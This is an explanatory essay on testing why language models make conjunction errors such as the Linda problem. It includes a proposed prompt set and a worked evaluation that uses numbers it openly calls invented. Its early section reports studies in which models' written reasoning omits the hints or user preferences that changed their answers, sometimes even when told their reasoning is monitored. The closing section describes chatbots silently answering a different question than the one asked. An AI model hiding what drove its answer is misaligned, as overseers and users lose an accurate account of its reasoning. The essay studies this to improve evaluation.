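Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, found such a gap when they gave 15 open-weight models 5,000 prompts containing clues to someone's preferences, such as whether the person was liberal or conservative. Eleven of the models were also given the clues without the task, and each identified the right preference more than 80% of the time. In the full task, only 43% to 58% of the answers followed the preference, depending on how the clue was presented.

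The third option is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, known as a chain of thought. Because it comes first, the model can't invent it to fit an answer it has already written. It can also be revealing, as when o1 was given an altered version of the Linda problem and mentioned the "classic form". But a model may already be almost certain to give a particular answer when it starts writing, and the reasoning may leave out whatever made that answer so likely.

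### How often written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers usually measure such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a planted hint. They keep the cases where the hint changed the answer and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models this way, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint in 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it had changed. For hints that exploited a tendency to agree with the user, the overall figure was 53.9%. Young also cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

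These rates depend on how researchers count. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Where researchers look matters even more. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that final answers are shorter and keywords also pick up passing mentions.

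Gema and colleagues' experiment is closer to the Linda problem because some of its prompts made the model infer a person's preference from raw material such as emails or browsing history. Other prompts summarised the preference. When an answer followed the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference. They also stated it less often when the clue came from a software tool instead of the user's message, and the drop ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close that second gap.

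A model also has to infer what the asker of the Linda question wants. If its reasoning never mentions the asker, that is only weak evidence against the intent reading. Young cites another result that weakens this evidence further. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. A cue to what the asker means would usually be helpful, so a model might use it without mentioning it.

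Some researchers think these tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its final answer even though the hint did not influence its reasoning. Its tests, in which a "Stanford professor" recommends an answer, therefore use a language model instead of a keyword search to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

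When a model's explanation mentions the exclusive reading, the mention is more convincing if later steps depend on it. Suppose a model writes that "bank teller" must mean a teller who isn't a feminist, estimates 0.01 for that and 0.04 for the conjunction, and chooses the conjunction. The 0.01 is consistent with the 0.04 only on the exclusive reading. A model that wrote the same explanation but then estimated 0.05 for "bank teller" would not have used that reading.

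*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes a more direct test. The tester stops the model's reasoning at different points, has it continue many times from each, and sees where the mix of final answers changes. If 30% of the continuations chose the conjunction before the sentence about non-feminist tellers and 90% did so after it, that sentence probably influenced the answer. If 90% already did so before the first sentence, the written interpretation would more likely be a justification for an answer the model was already likely to give.

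### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tried to make models acknowledge hints more often by adding a fixed pattern to their activations. The overall rate changed substantially only for Gemma-3 12B. Even an increase would be hard to interpret, because the added pattern might draw the model's attention to that hint without making its stated reasoning a more accurate account of how it reaches answers in general.

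Researchers can also train a small detector, called a probe, to read information from a model's activations. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained probes by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, so they didn't need to know which statements were true. A tester could train a different probe to distinguish "a bank teller, feminist or not" from "a bank teller and not a feminist", then apply it to the short option in the Linda question.

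Those two projects studied hints and negation rather than how models understand conjunctions. Even if a probe detected the exclusive reading, the model's answer might not depend on it. To find out, a researcher would have to change the part of the activations that represents that reading and see whether the model switched to "bank teller".

### Two ways to read a probability

A tester who says that a model gave the conjunction a higher probability may have measured it in either of two ways. One is to ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes", since a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The other is to ask the model to write down a probability.

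A model's next-word probability of "yes" doesn't measure the probability it assigns to a claim. A model that is certain Linda has a 5% chance of being a bank teller should answer "no" every time when asked whether she is one. Its probability of "yes" would then be close to 0 for both that question and the conjunction, and a small difference between those two values might have nothing to do with Linda.

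Stated probabilities have a different weakness, because models favour a few round values. Li, He and Li (2026) collected 960 stated probabilities from the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B for *Beyond Calibration*, and 70.1% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. As with counts out of 100, rounding like this could hide a small conjunction error in answers about Linda.

Li and colleagues compared both methods with Jev, which returns probabilities directly. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. Of these, 100 were pairs of sentences, labeled by whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, the systems judged separately whether "the label is X" and "the label is not X" were true. The probabilities of the two statements should add up to 1.

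| | Average distance from 1 | Average total | "Yes" to both (of 480 pairs) | "No" to both (of 480 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, next word | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |

The first two rows cover the same model and questions, but the inconsistencies tended in opposite directions. With next-word probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in about two-fifths of the pairs. Its average probability for the label meaning that one sentence follows from the other was 0.11 for the statement and only 0.42 for its negation. With stated numbers, it more often accepted both. Neither result can simply be treated as what the model believes, because the method of reading the probability changes the size and direction of the inconsistency.

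The experiment used one language model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, so other models may be more consistent. Li and colleagues used only one wording for each negation, but they also asked about the same event in another form ("the label is either Y or Z"). Jev's answers to the two forms differed by 0.060 on average, so some of its apparent trouble with negation may be sensitivity to wording.

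Another of their checks resembles the conjunction rule. If the label is Y, it can't be X, so "the label is Y" can't be more probable than "the label is not X", just as "feminist bank teller" can't be more probable than "bank teller". Jev broke this rule by more than 5 percentage points in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's next-word probabilities did so in 14.5%.

The next-word method probably contributed to Qwen's errors. Averaged over all the items, the narrow statement ("the label is X") should get 1/3 and the broad one ("the label is not X") 2/3. The next-word averages were about 0.24 and 0.50, so the broad statement fell further below its correct value, which narrowed the gap between the two. In the Linda problem, the correct answers differ by only 0.01. A method that lowered the probability of "bank teller" slightly more than that of the conjunction would produce a conjunction error even if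 the model's stated probabilities were in the right order. Qwen's bias may be specific to statements about what a label isn't, so this possibility still needs to be tested.

A model can also look better when judged by its next-word probabilities rather than its written answers. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* reports near-perfect accuracy for Llama-2-70B by this measure. *Instructed to Bias* used different methods to read the answers of base and tuned models, which could account for some of the difference it found between them.

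Jev gives no separate written answer, but it takes yes-or-no questions as well as choice questions, and for these it returns the probability of "yes". Jev's developer warns that a choice is relative to the options offered, while a yes-or-no answer is absolute. In Li and colleagues' data, the two formats' probabilities for the same label differed by 0.091 on average. When Jev was asked about each of the three labels separately, the probabilities of "yes" added up to 1.14 on average, although exactly one label applied.

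Jev's errors on the 30 conjunction scenarios came from choice questions, where the probabilities of the two statements have to add up to 1. Asking about each statement in a separate yes-or-no question would remove that constraint and show how many of the errors remain.

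## A set of prompts that tells the readings apart

Asking separate yes-or-no questions would remove only one possible cause of Jev's conjunction errors. To find out why a particular model makes the error, a tester needs several versions of the same scenario, each removing a different possible cause. Before looking at the model's answers, the tester should write down which answers to expect if each cause were the real one.

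### One scenario in ten versions

The scenario should be new, so that the model can't recall the answer. This one is about a man called Ruben:

> Ruben is 46. He grew up beside a harbour, repaired wooden boats in his twenties, and keeps a dinghy in his garage.

Suppose a man who fits this sketch has a 0.05 probability of singing in a choir, and a choir singer who fits it has a 0.8 probability of sailing every summer. The right answers are then the same as in the Linda example: 0.05 for the short statement, 0.04 for the conjunction and 0.01 for a choir singer who doesn't sail. The tester puts each version in a new conversation, after the sketch.

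| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | Which is more probable? (A) Ruben sings in a choir. (B) Ruben sings in a choir and goes sailing every summer. Answer with one letter. |
| Reversed order | The plain choice with the two statements swapped. |
| "Whether or not" | The plain choice, but (A) is: Ruben sings in a choir, whether or not he goes sailing every summer. |
| Third option | Which is most probable? (A) and (B) as in the plain choice, and (C) Ruben sings in a choir and does not go sailing every summer. |
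| Counts | Imagine 10,000 men who fit this description. How many of them sing in a choir? How many of them sing in a choir and go sailing every summer? |
| Scoring rule | Give a probability *r* from 0 to 1 for each statement. Your penalty for each is (1 − *r*)² if it is true and *r*² if it is false. Make the total penalty you expect as small as possible. |
| Separate questions | In one conversation: What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that Ruben sings in a choir? In another: the same question about the longer statement. |
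| Two additions | Which is most probable? (A) Ruben sings in a choir. (B) Ruben sings in a choir and goes sailing every summer. (C) Ruben sings in a choir and has a mobile phone. |
| Unlikely addition | The plain choice with "teaches sailing" in place of "goes sailing every summer". |
| Altered Linda | The original Linda sketch and its two usual statements, but with "or" in place of "and" in the longer one. |

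The version with two additions is modelled on the question about the violinist. The phone is the more likely addition (say 0.98) because nearly everyone has one, but the sketch is much better evidence for sailing than for having a phone. The order of the statements should vary at random, as in the original question, which *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* prints in full.

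The "or" in the last version makes the longer statement more probable than the shorter one. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* includes an altered version of the Linda problem, but it has been public since 2025, and newer models may have trained on it.

Seemingly harmless details in a prompt can affect the answers. Jhang began each separate question with "Using common sense, how likely is it", which may encourage a casual reading of "probable". The café scenario that Chadimová and colleagues borrowed from Suri and colleagues originally began by telling the model to pretend to be an agent who can do anything, which may lead a model to answer as that character would.

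Asking for a single letter also matters. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, let models answer freely and used software to find the text that best matched one of the options. Here that method could mistake the conjunction for the short statement, because every answer that contains the conjunction also contains the short statement.

The probabilities above are guesses, and the model's may differ. The tester can check by asking whether Ruben is more likely to be a choir singer who sails every summer or one who doesn't. Neither description includes the other, so the conjunction rule doesn't apply, and the answer shows whether the exclusive reading would favour the conjunction for this model. The same question, asked about teaching sailing, should show that the model rates a choir singer like Ruben as more likely not to teach it.

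### What each cause predicts

The table lists how often each cause, acting alone, should lead to an error. For the version with two additions, it lists which conjunction should account for more of the errors.

| Version | Exclusive reading | "Probable" taken as "fits the sketch" | Informative answering | Faulty judgement | Recall of Linda | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | many | many | many | many | few | up to half |
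| Reversed order | many | many | many | many | few | up to half |
| "Whether or not" | few | many | many | fewer | few | up to half |
| Third option | few | many | many | fewer | few | up to two-thirds |
| Counts | many | few | few | fewer | unclear | up to half |
| Scoring rule | many | few | few | fewer | unclear | up to half |
| Separate questions | few | many | few | many | unclear | up to half |
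| Two additions | phone | sailing | usually sailing | sailing or phone | unclear | even split |
| Unlikely addition | few | many | few | many | few | few |
| Altered Linda | few | few | few | few | many | few |

A model could still use the exclusive reading when a prompt asks for counts or includes a scoring rule, because both versions put the two statements side by side. If the prompt offers two conjunctions, one adding sailing and the other a phone, the exclusive reading makes the one with the phone the most probable answer. On that reading, (A) means a choir singer who neither sails nor has a phone, which has a probability of only 0.0002, less than either conjunction.

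Faulty judgement has two entries in that row because the accounts of it predict different choices. Someone who judges by support will choose sailing, while someone who averages the two probabilities will choose the phone. Reversing the order reveals a preference for one position, which could otherwise be mistaken for any of the causes in the table, but it doesn't separate those causes from each other.

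A model might also choose sailing only because phones have nothing to do with the topic, which is the objection Chung and colleagues raised to the violinist experiment. Replacing the phone with "does not own a yacht" would help, because both additions would then be about boats. Most men like Ruben don't own a yacht, so this addition is still more probable than sailing every summer, though the sketch counts slightly against it.

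### A clearer question is also an easier one

The table lists fewer errors in four places under faulty judgement, and these are the main obstacle to interpreting the results. The phrase "whether or not he goes sailing" makes clear that the short statement covers choir singers who sail. That removes the exclusive reading, but it also shows that one option contains the other, which a poor reasoner has overlooked. If errors fall, the model may have understood the question better or reasoned better about it.

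Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *On the study of statistical intuitions*, called this kind of help a Socratic hint, after Socrates, who led his pupils to an answer through a series of easy questions. Their example is the question of which of two hospitals, one large and one small, more often has days when over 60% of the babies born are boys. The answer is the small one, because small samples vary more. Students find this hard, but almost anyone will answer correctly after agreeing that a day's births are a sample and that large samples are more trustworthy. By then the tester has taught them the answer and can't tell whether they would have found it on their own.

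The same article contains evidence that a clearer presentation can improve reasoning about Linda. When only the two critical statements appeared, 86% of undergraduates without statistical training chose the conjunction, but only 50% of psychology graduate students did. When the two statements appeared in a list of eight, over 80% of both groups made the error. The exclusive reading can't easily explain why the graduates did better with the short list, because the short list makes the contrast between the two statements at least as strong. More likely, the short list made the inclusion easier to see, and the graduates knew what it implied about the probabilities.

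Only 43% of undergraduates accepted the argument that Linda is less likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, compared with 83% of the graduates. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished people who don't recognise a rule from people who accept it but fail to apply it, and a hint about inclusion mainly helps the second group. Current models can state the conjunction rule on request, so they probably resemble the graduates. If so, this problem is worse with models than with most people.

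The phrase "whether or not" also seems to make the statement about bank work sound more likely, because it introduces a trait that suits Linda. Tversky and Kahneman had three groups each rate the likelihood of one statement on a scale from 1 to 9. "Bank teller" averaged 3.3, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" 3.9, and the conjunction 4.5, although the first two statements mean the same thing. A model with the same tendency would make fewer errors on the "whether or not" version even if it had neither interpreted the question differently nor noticed that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers.

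### Comparisons that get round the problem

The most useful comparison is between the same clarification used with a likely addition (sailing every summer) and with an unlikely one (teaching sailing). The exclusive reading can explain errors with the likely addition but not with the unlikely one. If the clarification works by removing that reading, it should reduce errors with the likely addition and barely affect errors with the unlikely one. If it works by pointing out the inclusion, it should reduce both. Both clarified statements mention sailing, so the effect of mentioning a fitting trait should be similar in the two versions.

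The detail added in this comparison needs to be unlikely but still fit the sketch. If it were "speaks Finnish", even a poor reasoner would avoid the conjunction, so the clarification would have no errors to reduce.

A second control adds an unrelated phrase of the same length as the real clarification: "Ruben sings in a choir, whether or not he eats mushrooms every week." This also makes the statement longer and odder, but it leaves open whether (A) includes men who sail, so any change it produces is an effect of the extra words.

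The tester can also explain the logic without clarifying the statement. The prompt could begin, "Every red car is a car, so there can't be more red cars than cars." This should help a model that overlooks the inclusion, whichever addition the prompt uses. It shouldn't help a model that takes (A) to mean "and doesn't sail", because on that reading neither option contains the other. This control is imperfect because the reminder also makes the prompt look like a logic test, which may lead the model to read (A) literally.

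The strongest test of faulty judgement combines two of the versions by asking about each statement in its own conversation and adding the scoring rule to both. The model never sees both statements, so it can't read one in contrast to the other, and the prompt doesn't reveal that one implies the other. The scoring rule defines "probability" exactly and gives no extra credit for a more specific statement. If the conjunction still gets the higher probability on average over many scenarios, the main remaining explanation based on intent is that the model reads "and" in an unusual sense. Asking the separate questions without the scoring rule as well would show how much the result depends on the word "probability".

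This advantage is greater with models than with people. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people who answer several similar questions notice what changes between them and conclude that it must matter, even when it doesn't. A model that keeps no memory between conversations can answer each version without having seen the others.

### Many scenarios instead of many repeats

Five hundred repeats of one question reveal little about other questions, and a formula shows how little. Suppose a tester asks about *k* scenarios *r* times each, and the answers to the same scenario have a correlation of ρ. The number of independent answers that would carry the same information about the overall error rate is:

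effective number = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*r* − 1) × ρ)

In the study by Imperatrice and colleagues, Jev gave the same answer every time for 20 of the 30 scenarios, which puts ρ at 0.73 or higher. The 15,000 responses therefore give no more information about the overall rate than about 41 responses to different scenarios would. Asking once about each of 200 scenarios would give far more.

The tester should then compare versions within each scenario, because some scenarios are harder than others. The relevant counts are the scenarios the model gets wrong only in the first version and those it gets wrong only in the second. If the change of wording has no effect, these counts should be about equal.

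Adding a third option can also raise the error rate of a model that guesses a lot, because a guess is wrong half the time with two options and two-thirds of the time with three. In the third-option version, noise is the only cause in the table likely to make a model choose "sings in a choir and does not go sailing", so the number of times it does so is a rough estimate of how often guesses land on any one option.

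Some models may make too few errors to analyse. The five models tested on *OptimismBench* made conjunction errors at rates of 0% to 10% in English. A model with a 5% rate would make about 10 errors in 200 scenarios. If a clarification corrected eight of them and caused one new error, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 4% of the time, and there would be too few errors to compare likely with unlikely additions. Testing such a model would require more scenarios, or scenarios that induce the error more often.

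Finding tempting scenarios by running the plain choice and keeping those the model got wrong biases any comparison that reuses those results. If a model errs at random half the time, its error rate on the kept scenarios will fall from 100% to 50% when the tester tries a new wording, even if the wording did nothing. A tester who selects scenarios this way has to run the plain choice on them again before making any comparison.

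The rule for handling missing answers also needs to be fixed in advance. Jhang recalculated results with every missing answer set to 0% or 100%, whichever would weaken the conclusion most. In a test of hindsight on Gemini 3.8 Flash, only one item out of 90 was incomplete, but filling it in this way reduced the estimated effect of a change in answer format from 1.64 percentage points to 1.14. The interval, which had started just above zero, now ran from −0.79 to 3.18.

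### A worked evaluation with invented numbers

All the results in this example are invented. A tester writes 200 scenarios like Ruben's, each with a likely and an unlikely addition, and asks a model about every version once. The order of the two main statements is random for each scenario and stays the same across versions. The errors, out of 200, are:

| Version | Likely addition | Unlikely addition |
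|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 120 | 40 |
| "Whether or not" with an irrelevant activity | 116 | 38 |
| Reminder about red cars | 107 | 29 |
| "Whether or not" with the added event | 44 | 30 |
| Counts | 106 | not asked |
| Scoring rule | 104 | not asked |

The plain choice produces errors in 60% of scenarios with a likely addition. With 200 scenarios, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the rate is above the 50% that noise or guessing could produce. Reversing the order of the options changes the rate to 59%, which rules out a strong preference for one position.

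The clarification lowers the error rate to 22%. The model gets 80 scenarios wrong only in the plain version, 4 wrong only in the clarified version, 40 wrong in both and 76 right in both. The rate falls by 38 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If the tester had treated the two sets of answers as coming from unrelated scenarios, the margin would have been about 9 points.

A fall of that size is still compatible with better reasoning, so the tester turns to the second column. Compared with the irrelevant phrase, the clarification lowers the error rate by 36 points for likely additions (from 58% to 22%) but by only 4 points for unlikely ones (from 19% to 15%). The difference is 32 points:

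(58 − 22) − (19 − 15) = 32

That calculation may overstate the support for the exclusive reading, because the second column had fewer errors to remove. A stricter calculation assumes that better reasoning removes the same *share* of errors from both columns. The clarification left 30 of the 38 errors about unlikely additions. If it had left the same share of errors about likely additions, their rate would have fallen from 58% to about 46%. The actual rate is 22%, which leaves 24 points for the exclusive reading to explain. Results from the reminder about red cars are consistent with this. It lowers errors by 6.5 points for likely additions and 5.5 points for unlikely ones, so explaining the logic helps a little in both columns but can't account for the fall from 58% to 22%.

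The versions with counts and with the scoring rule lower the error rate only to 53% and 52%, so neither a loose sense of "probable" nor a preference for informative answers is the main cause. With three options, the model makes 58 errors, 50 on the conjunction with the added event and 8 on the one without it. If guesses account for those 8, they probably account for about 8 of the 50 as well. That leaves 42 errors that guessing doesn't explain, close to the 44 in the clarified version.

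In the version with two additions, 74 of the 110 wrong answers choose the more likely addition and 36 choose the better-supported one. The exclusive reading predicts most of those 74 answers. When the tester asks about the statements separately, with the scoring rule, the conjunction gets the higher probability in only 28 scenarios, and its probability is 2.9 points lower on average.

The tester can conclude that the exclusive reading causes roughly 24 to 32 points of the 60% error rate. Some faulty judgement probably remains, because the model still chooses the conjunction in 15% of scenarios where the addition is unlikely and the statement is clear. Some of these errors could be noise, which the tester can check by repeating those 30 questions.

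The second column is decisive. If errors for unlikely additions had fallen from 38% to 14%, rather than to 30%, the clarification would have removed almost the same share of errors in both columns, since errors for likely additions fell from 60% to 22%. The natural conclusion would then be that the clarification had improved the model's reasoning.

### Conversation and detail also move the scores

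All these comparisons assume that nothing else changes between versions. Research on other biases suggests that an earlier message in the conversation is enough to change the result. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested eight models, most of them released in 2024, on nine biases such as anchoring and loss aversion, but not on the conjunction error. The models made each decision with no earlier message from a user, after a neutral one, and after one in which the user reasoned in a biased way.

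Each bias score compares how a model answers neutral and slanted versions of the same problem. The averages below ignore the direction of the difference, so 0 means no measured bias and 1 is the maximum.

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
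| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

The neutral message alone significantly raised the score in seven of the eight models and significantly lowered it in the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In five models, the biased message produced a significantly lower score than the neutral one. A user's bias did not specifically encourage the same bias in the model.

The neutral condition, however, also split the problem across several messages and included a reply from the model before the decision. Because the scores ignore direction, bias and erratic answers can look the same. A model that scored +0.4 on half the problems and −0.4 on the other half would average 0.4 in this table, although it leaned neither way overall. The results are a good reason to keep the conversation the same across versions, but weaker evidence that conversation makes models more biased.

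In a conjunction test, each version of the question needs its own conversation, or the same neutral opening as the others. Clarifying the question in the same conversation, after the model has chosen the conjunction, would change the wording, add an earlier exchange and hint that the first answer was wrong, all at once.

Adding detail to a prompt can also raise or lower a bias score, so the clarification needs a control of equal length. Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases and collected over 2.8 million responses. They used 220 scenarios that psychologists helped to write and five levels of detail, from a bare question to one with explanations and extra facts. More detail reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9% for availability (judging events by how easily they come to mind), but it increased overattribution (explaining behaviour by someone's character instead of their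 situation) by up to 8.8%.

Knipper and colleagues' test of judgement by resemblance can also score a sensible answer as an error. In their example, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt, and the question is which one is the therapist. Clothes are evidence of someone's job, so it is reasonable to choose the person in dress trousers, but the test counts that choice as bias on the grounds that both people are equally likely to be the therapist. The conjunction rule is a firmer standard, but only when the model and the tester mean the same thing by the two statements.

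### Versions without published results

Much of this set is untried on current models. Imperatrice and colleagues ran the plain choice in both orders on Jev, and Jhang ran separate questions on several language models. Nobody appears to have published results from current models for the "whether or not" version, the third option, counts or bets. Neither Jhang nor Imperatrice and colleagues used an explicit scoring rule or the violinist design. Both have made study materials public, so a tester could add the missing versions to scenarios that already have baseline results, preferably before newer models train on those scenarios.

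## What each reading means for trust

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether, this winter, their elderly father is more likely to have a fall or to fall on his icy front steps. The chatbot chooses the steps. This is a conjunction error because the chance of any fall includes the chance of a fall on the steps (for example, 20% in total, with 12% on the steps and 8% elsewhere). How much the error matters depends on what the person wanted to know and why the chatbot made it.

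If the chatbot took the question to be about where a fall is most likely, its answer is correct and useful, because the family then knows to salt the steps. The same answer could do harm if the person were choosing between two equally priced insurance policies, one covering any fall and one covering only falls on the steps. The broader policy pays out whenever the narrower one does, and it also covers a fall elsewhere, which has an 8% chance of happening.

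If the chatbot understood the question and misjudged the probabilities, the family has reason to doubt its other probabilities too, including those that nobody can check against a simple rule. A system that rates a fall on icy steps as more probable than a fall may also overestimate the chance of other detailed scenarios, such as the success of a business plan that needs five things to go right.

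Reliance on memory creates a different problem, because a good record on famous puzzles, like Jev's, doesn't show whether a model will correctly answer a question about someone's father.

When software acts on a model's probability, a conjunction error can do harm even if it comes from a different reading of the question. Suppose a building's control system asks a model how likely a pump is to fail this week, and how likely it is to fail and flood the basement. The system calls an engineer if the probability of failure is above 3%. The right answers are 5% and 4%. A model that takes "fail" to mean "fail without causing a flood" returns 1% and 4%, so the system doesn't call an engineer, even though both estimates are correct under the model's reading.

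The right fix still depends on the cause. If the model misread the question, the developer can ask about failure "with or without a flood". If its judgement is faulty, that wording won't help, but the developer could ask how likely the pump is to fail and how likely a flood is if it does, then have the software multiply the two. The result can't break the conjunction rule, though both estimates may still be wrong. If the model passed its tests from memory, the developer needs new tests, preferably about pump failures.

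An evaluator who publishes an error rate as a "bias score" encourages readers to expect similar errors elsewhere. That expectation has some support if the errors come from faulty reasoning. If the model answered a different question, the score measures a disagreement about what the prompt meant and may change when someone else writes the prompt. If the model recalled answers it had already seen, the score mostly makes it look better than it is.

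### A set of bets that loses whatever happens

The usual argument that inconsistent probabilities are costly relies on a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. It works only if anyone who gives an event a probability of *q* should be willing to pay up to *q* for a contract that pays 1 if the event happens, and to sell that contract for *q* or more. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) calls this the fair-price assumption.

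Suppose a model gives Ruben, the man with the dinghy, a 5% probability of singing in a choir and a 20% probability of both singing in a choir and sailing every summer. For $5, a bettor buys a contract from the model that pays $100 if Ruben sings in a choir. The bettor then sells the model a contract for $20 that pays $100 if Ruben does both. The bettor is now $15 ahead, before any payouts.

| What is true of Ruben | Choir contract pays the bettor | Bettor pays on the conjunction | Bettor's total profit |
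|---|---|---|---|
| He sings and sails | $100 | $100 | $15 |
| He sings but doesn't sail | $100 | $0 | $115 |
| He doesn't sing | $0 | $0 | $15 |

The bettor doesn't need to know anything about Ruben, and the profit doesn't show whether 5% is too low or 20% is too high. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) makes the same point about bets spread over time, which exploit a forecaster whose current probabilities differ from those it expects to hold after seeing new evidence. If the largest such difference for any event is *D*, a bettor can guarantee that the forecaster loses up to *D* / (1 + *D*) of its wealth, or about 13% when *D* is 0.15. But even a large guaranteed loss doesn't imply that either set of probabilities is inaccurate.

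A Dutch book also depends on what the contracts mean. Suppose the model took "sings in a choir" to mean "sings and doesn't sail", and so priced that contract at $1 and the contract on both singing and sailing at $4. The bettor buys the first, sells the second and collects $3. If the contracts follow the model's interpretation and Ruben both sings and sails, the choir contract pays nothing and the bettor loses $97. The profit is certain only if the contracts follow the literal wording. A model that reads the short statement this way is therefore coherent under its own interpretation, but it will still lose money to anyone who can hold it to the literal wording.

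### How large the guaranteed loss is

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the loss for 15 models. They used 100 cases, each consisting of one stock on one day in late 2025. The model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and estimated the probability that the next day's return would fall within a given range. Four basic ranges, from a large fall to a large rise, combine into 14 events, such as "any rise". The researchers asked about each event in a separate session, as would happen if the questions came from different users. A program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

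Andrews and Sarkar divide that profit by the total stake, counting each contract at its full payout. The two contracts on Ruben total $200, so a profit of $15 is 0.075 per dollar. This is also the size of the smallest correction that would make Ruben's two probabilities coherent. Changing both to 12.5% moves each by 7.5 percentage points, and if both moved by less, they would still be incoherent.

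In one set of answers about a stock, a small fall had a probability of 0.4000 and a small rise 0.3833, but "a small fall or a small rise" had 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Betting equally on all three events guarantees a profit of about 0.011 per dollar.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At the upper end, at least one probability in a typical set would have to move by about 20 percentage points. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Random variation doesn't explain much either, at least for gpt-oss-120b, which gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time.

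Questions that combined two stocks or two days increased the loss. Adding any event to the list can raise the loss but not lower it, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length, and those with tighter logical links still produced larger losses. The exclusive reading is an unlikely cause, because the model received one event at a time and the combined questions asked about "both of the following".

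When Andrews and Sarkar added a short, irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast, the guaranteed profit rose by as much as tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but put the probability at about 70%. Mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% also increased the profit. They tested this only on gpt-oss-120b, the most coherent of the 15 models, so even a tenfold rise brings the profit to only about 0.02.

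The note with the 70% guess is a less clear case of bad reasoning than it seems, because giving some weight to the user's opinion could be defensible within each session. The guess applied to whichever event the question was about, so the user put a rise at 70% in one session and *no* rise at 70% in another. A model that moved a tenth of the way from 50% towards the guess would give 52% to both, allowing a guaranteed profit of 0.02. Responding to the coffee or the phone battery is harder to excuse.

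The models with more coherent forecasts also tended to have more accurate ones (rank correlation 0.91). This agrees with Potash's finding that inconsistency can be a warning sign of error. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, since, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Coherence on one subject doesn't carry over to another, either. When gpt-oss-120b saw each statement separately in Jhang's problems about people, it rated the conjunction an average of 9.6 percentage points above the less likely conjunct. That implies a guaranteed profit of at least 0.048 per dollar, more than 20 times the model's figure for stocks. Differences in settings may account for part of the gap, but a developer who had checked this model only on stock returns would have had little warning of its larger errors on problems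 about people.

When gpt-oss-120b saw all 14 events in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Filbry and colleagues found something similar with forecasting questions about politics, technology and other subjects. Their checks included nested events, where the narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the sets of answers allowed a Dutch book when the models answered in separate chats. Within one dialogue, the rate across all the rules fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates don't measure how large the losses would be.

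Software developers could therefore improve consistency by asking related questions together. But the contrast between "the pump will fail" and "the pump will fail and flood the basement" invites the exclusive reading, so the prompt also needs the words "with or without a flood".

People are unlikely to exploit a chatbot's inconsistent probabilities with bets it is sure to lose, so what matters in practice is whether poor handling of probability leads to poor decisions. Filbry and colleagues tested this with the guessing game Twenty Questions and with an invented task in which models chose experiments to identify a protein. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal on the simpler version of the protein task. The shortfalls came from handling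 new evidence badly, and a conjunction error alone doesn't show that a model does this.

### Answering a different question without saying so

In the insurance example, the chatbot could have prevented the harm by replying that a fall on the steps is more likely than a fall anywhere else. That answer uses the same interpretation but makes it explicit, so the person can see that it doesn't settle which policy to buy. Answering a different question without saying so is risky even when the interpretation is sensible, because the user has no reason to check for the change.

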